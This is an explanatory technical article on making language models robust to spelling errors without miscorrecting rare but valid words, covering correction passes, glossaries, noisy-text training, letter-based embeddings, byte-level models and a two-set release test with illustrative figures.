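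The rule for numbers makes sense, but the rule for words is riskier. According to the prompt, letter typos often produce words with no meaning, but a real word like "futtock" also has no meaning for a model that never learned it. A model that followed the prompt literally might wrongly correct "futtock" and miss the typo in "a letter form the bank", because "form" is a real word.

A safer instruction would be: "Take each word as written unless it makes no sense in context and closely resembles a word that does. If your answer depends on a doubtful word, say how you read it." The second sentence lets the user catch a misreading they would otherwise miss.

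Instructions can have large side effects. The caution in Omar and colleagues' medical prompts may have made models doubt real terms as well as invented ones. When Yan and colleagues told models to take problems literally, one model's score on the original problems fell by nearly half.

### A correction pass before the model

Many companies run a spelling corrector over text before passing it to their main system, according to Sperduti and Moreo. This works with any model, including closed ones. But the main model receives only the corrected text, so it can't recover a word that the corrector has overwritten. In *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022) give the example of a corrector that changes "aleph" to "alpha" and so breaks a mathematical statement. They report that a corrector consistently lowered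 BERT's accuracy on a set of film reviews, by 0.5 to 2 points.

Language models can be much better correctors than older programs. Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, trained several models on about 5,000 sentences in each of nine languages. They scored the corrections with a measure called F0.5, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the corrector's changes that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of errors that it fixes):

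$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The score weights precision more heavily than recall, because a wrong correction is worse than a missed error. A corrector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.82, and one with the two values reversed scores 0.64. The table gives results for four of the languages, as percentages.

| Language | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 270M | Best conventional program |
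|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 95.1 | 94.1 | 39.5 |
| French | 87.2 | 69.1 | 47.0 |
| Turkish | 75.5 | 38.1 | 44.2 |
| Bulgarian | 48.7 | 33.6 | 42.0 |

The small model, with 270 million parameters, would take little compute to run on every message, but it did worse than a conventional program in Turkish and Bulgarian.

A high F0.5 doesn't guarantee few wrong corrections in use, because the score depends on how common errors are in the test text. The corrector in the earlier example, which fixed 90% of errors and changed 1% of correct words, would score 0.84 if one word in 20 were wrong, but 0.36 at that example's rate of one in 200. A team should therefore measure F0.5 on text with a realistic error rate.

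To limit the damage, the team can give the corrector a list of names and technical terms that it must not change. The team can also pass both the original and the corrected text to the main model, which can then reject a bad correction.

Rules that standardize characters without guessing at words are safer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on altered versions of simple questions. Decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 53%. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which first converts such characters to plain ones, lost only 11%. But the same conversion turns "10²" into "102".

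Trimming repeated letters is another rule of this kind. Li and colleagues found that the vectors of words such as "amazinggggg" usually moved further from "amazing" as the number of extra tokens grew. Trimming the letters would prevent this but also remove the writer's emphasis.

### Glossaries and retrieved definitions

If a model hasn't learned a term such as "angel shot", a program can look it up in a glossary and add the definition to the prompt. This doesn't make the model more likely to correct unusual words.

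A definition helps only if the model uses it well, and the WinoDict results show that models don't always do so. A definition might also help with terms that the model has learned but fails to apply, such as the brand names in Gallifant and colleagues' exam questions, where a glossary entry could supply the generic name.

The main danger is retrieving the wrong entry. A search that tolerates misspellings may return "hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine", which puts a misleading definition in the model's context. An exact search avoids this but finds nothing for the typo "hydralzine". When there is no exact match, the program could report this to the model and list the nearest entries as possibilities.

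The glossary can also cause errors when it defines a new meaning for an old word. If it gives only what "ice" means to drivers of electric cars, someone who asks about ice on the road may get a strange answer. Entries for such words should state where the new meaning applies.

A glossary also lengthens the prompt, by 500 tokens for ten entries of 50 tokens each, and someone has to keep it up to date. To test whether it helps, a team can ask each question with no definition, with the right one, and with the definition of a similarly spelled term. The last condition tests whether the model wrongly applies a definition meant for another word.

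### Training on noisy text

A team that can train its own model can add typos to some of the training text and keep the correct answers unchanged. The model then learns to give the same answer with or without the typos.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that training on text with damaged characters reduced the shift in a model's response to such damage from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with changes to whole words reduced it by the same amount, so the benefit may not depend on training on realistic typos.

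Stability isn't always desirable. A model's response should stay the same when "sugar" becomes "suger", but change when "sugar" becomes "butter". A measure that favors small changes in the response can't distinguish a model that repairs typos from one that ignores surprising words. The random words in BERT's training also risked teaching it to ignore surprising words.

Training on noisy text can also reduce accuracy on clean text, so *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) advises choosing the amount of noise carefully. *LEA* (2023) observes that such training mainly helps with errors similar to those in the training text, so a team should test with typos from a different source, such as real messages.

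To keep the model from treating unusual words as errors, the team can add training examples in which the surprising word is correct and determines the answer. For every passage with the misspelling "suger", the training text might include one in which someone puts butter in tea. The model then has to use the spelling to decide whether a surprising word is an error.

### Vectors built from a word's letters

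Sperduti and Moreo note that few new methods for handling misspellings have appeared since large language models arrived, probably because experiments on these models are expensive. Two earlier methods for encoders still show what a team might gain or lose by giving a model more information about spelling.

LOVE, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a small network to BERT. The network reads a word's letters and pieces and produces a single vector for the whole word. It learns from words that have their own token:

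1. Damage a word, for example by changing "butter" to "buttr", and have the network produce a vector $u$ for the result.
2. Pull $u$ towards BERT's own embedding of "butter", $u^+$.
3. Push $u$ away from the vectors of other words, $u^-$, including some with similar spellings but different meanings, such as "batter".

The loss for each damaged word is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,u^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,u^+)/\tau} + \sum e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,u^-)/\tau}}$$

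where "sim" measures similarity and $\tau$ is 0.07. Suppose that "buttr" has a similarity of 0.8 to "butter" and 0.7 to "batter", the only other word. The fraction is then about 0.81, so training continues to separate "buttr" from "batter". This step matters: without the similarly spelled words, LOVE's accuracy on film reviews fell from 81.4% to 78.6% in a test that used its vectors without BERT.

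Once trained, LOVE replaces the pieces of every word that BERT would split. The table shows the effect on two tasks with simulated scanning errors in the text: judging film reviews (accuracy) and finding names in news text (F1 score, as a percentage).

| Error probability | Reviews, BERT | Reviews, with LOVE | Names, BERT | Names, with LOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
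| 10% | 88.2 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 88.3 |
| 30% | 78.9 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| 50% | 74.7 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| 90% | 60.1 | 63.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that LOVE makes BERT more robust without harming its original abilities. On names, however, LOVE lowered the score by 1.3 points on clean text and 1.5 points on lightly damaged text, and helped only when errors were very common. BERT splits many names into pieces because they are rare words, and LOVE replaces those pieces even when the name is spelled correctly. In a separate test with one typo per review, LOVE raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%. A single typo lowered BERT's score far more in that test than a 10% error probability did in the table, so the two tests probably used different kinds of typos.

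The other method, *LEA*, is for encoders that read two texts together and decide whether they match. It increases the attention between similarly spelled words, so "samsng charger" can match "Samsung charger" even though "samsng" and "Samsung" have different tokens. It consistently helped with noisy text on five sets of product descriptions and remained competitive on clean text. But a system that used LEA to match prescriptions might give extra weight to the resemblance between "hydralazine" and "hydroxyzine", which it should ignore because they are different drugs.

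*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) applied a related idea to a small decoder with 124 million parameters. The model kept GPT-2's tokenizer but built each token's vector from the bytes that spell it. Across 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, its top prediction stayed the same within a pair more often than that of a version with ordinary embeddings. Both versions failed on some severe typos where the model also lacked the facts it needed.

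### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model reads the bytes that a computer uses to store text, without a learned vocabulary. In English, each letter is one byte. If "butter" is misspelled as "buttwr", only one of the six bytes changes, while a tokenizer may produce entirely different pieces.

The drawback of byte-level models is that they have to process longer sequences. GPT-2's tokens average 4.6 bytes in English web text, so a plain byte-level model has 4.6 times as many positions to process and about 21 times as many pairs of positions for attention to compare. Newer designs therefore group bytes into longer units before the main network processes them.

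*ByT5* (2021) found that a byte-level model lost less accuracy from noise than mT5, a similar model with a tokenizer, whether or not the noise had appeared in training. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) compared larger models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. On noisy text, the byte-level model averaged 64.3% and a Llama 3 model trained on the same data averaged 56.9%. Llama 3.1, which had 16 times as much training data, also averaged 64.3%. More data can therefore bring a token-based model up to the same average, but a team that trains its own model may find the byte-level design cheaper than 16 times the data.

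The kind of noise matters a lot. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H-Net, a byte-level model that learns where to divide the text. The table compares the largest version of H-Net with a token-based model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. Both learned only from clean text, and guessing would score 25%.

| HellaSwag text | Token-based model | H-Net |
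|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Repeated letters | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Missing letters | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Capitals separated by spaces | 31.6% | 31.1% |

Most of H-Net's advantage comes from the tests with capital letters. With missing letters, the closest of these conditions to ordinary typos, it led by 4.0 points, about the same as its 4.2-point lead on clean text. Both models lost about 27 points, a severe drop, but H-Net was somewhat more robust because it kept 26% of its score above chance, compared with 17% for the other model.

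Altıntaş and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. English spelling and grammar errors cut their byte-level model's accuracy by 4%, compared with an average of 11% across all 14 models. English noise, which included typos and scanning errors, cut it by 14%, close to the average of 15%. A model using Comma, an ordinary tokenizer, lost 5% on the first test and 11% on the second. The byte-level model was at a disadvantage because every model trained on the same number of tokens, which gave it only about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 278 for the Comma model.

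Teams no longer have to train a byte-level model from scratch. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) converted existing models using about 125 billion bytes of training text, instead of the trillions usually needed to train from scratch. The conversion lowered Llama 3.2 3B's MMLU score from 56.0 to 51.8 and Qwen 3 4B's from 73.0 to 68.5. A loss of more than 4 points on clean questions could easily outweigh the gain on the few messages where a typo matters.

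*Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model and greatly improved its accuracy on questions about the letters in words. Earlier byte-level models had not beaten the original Olmo 3 on those questions, so reading bytes does not by itself guarantee better results on spelling.

The HellaSwag tests used only damaged versions of ordinary text, so they don't show whether byte-level models are better at keeping correct but unexpected words. The letters of "hydralazine" are enough to identify the word, but a model that receives every letter may still give more weight to the context.

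### A release check with two test sets

Before releasing a remedy, a team should test it on one set of errors the model should correct and one set of unusual words it should keep. The errors should include typos that form real words, and the unusual words should include some that closely resemble more expected ones. The answer to each test question should depend on the erroneous or unusual word. Neither set should include items the team used to write the prompt or set the corrector's threshold.

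Suppose each set has 500 questions and the team is choosing between a correction pass and a prompt that tells the model to keep odd words or ask about them. All figures here are invented.

| | Errors to correct | Unusual words to keep |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 400 right (80%) | 425 right (85%) |
| Correction pass | 460 right (92%) | 375 right (75%) |
| Prompt | 420 right (84%) | 430 right (86%) |

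A test with only typos would favour the correction pass, which gains 12 points on errors but loses 10 on unusual words. If the pass turned 60 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right in the unusual-word set, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about 7 to 13 points. The prompt's one-point gain is less certain, because with 15 answers gained and 10 lost, the interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3.

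The better choice depends on how often each kind of word occurs and how much harm a misreading does. Let $N_e$ be the number of messages whose answer depends on an error, $N_k$ the number that depend on an unusual word, $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_k$ the changes in accuracy, and $w$ the harm of misreading an unusual word relative to that of misreading a typo. The net benefit is

$$B = N_e\,\Delta_e + w\,N_k\,\Delta_k$$

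Suppose out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 depend on an error and 100 on an unusual word. The correction pass produces 120 more right answers on errors and 10 fewer on unusual words, while the prompt produces 40 more on errors and 1 more on unusual words.

| Harm of misreading an unusual word, relative to a typo | Correction pass | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | +110 | +41 |
| 7 times | +50 | +47 |
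| 20 times | −80 | +60 |

A shop's search box might reasonably use the correction pass, but in a clinic, where an unusual word may be a drug's name, it could do more harm than having no remedy.

The team must also count unnecessary questions to the user. The clean versions of items in the error set can help, because the model should have no reason to question them. If the prompt made the model query 5% of ordinary messages, users would get about 5,000 needless questions and 41 more right answers.

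Even if the model asks no questions about the 500 clean items, the true rate of such questions could be as high as 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000 messages. The team should therefore also run the prompt on several thousand ordinary messages and count the questions, which doesn't require an answer key. The team can check the correction pass on the same messages by listing every word the corrector changes and having someone review a sample.
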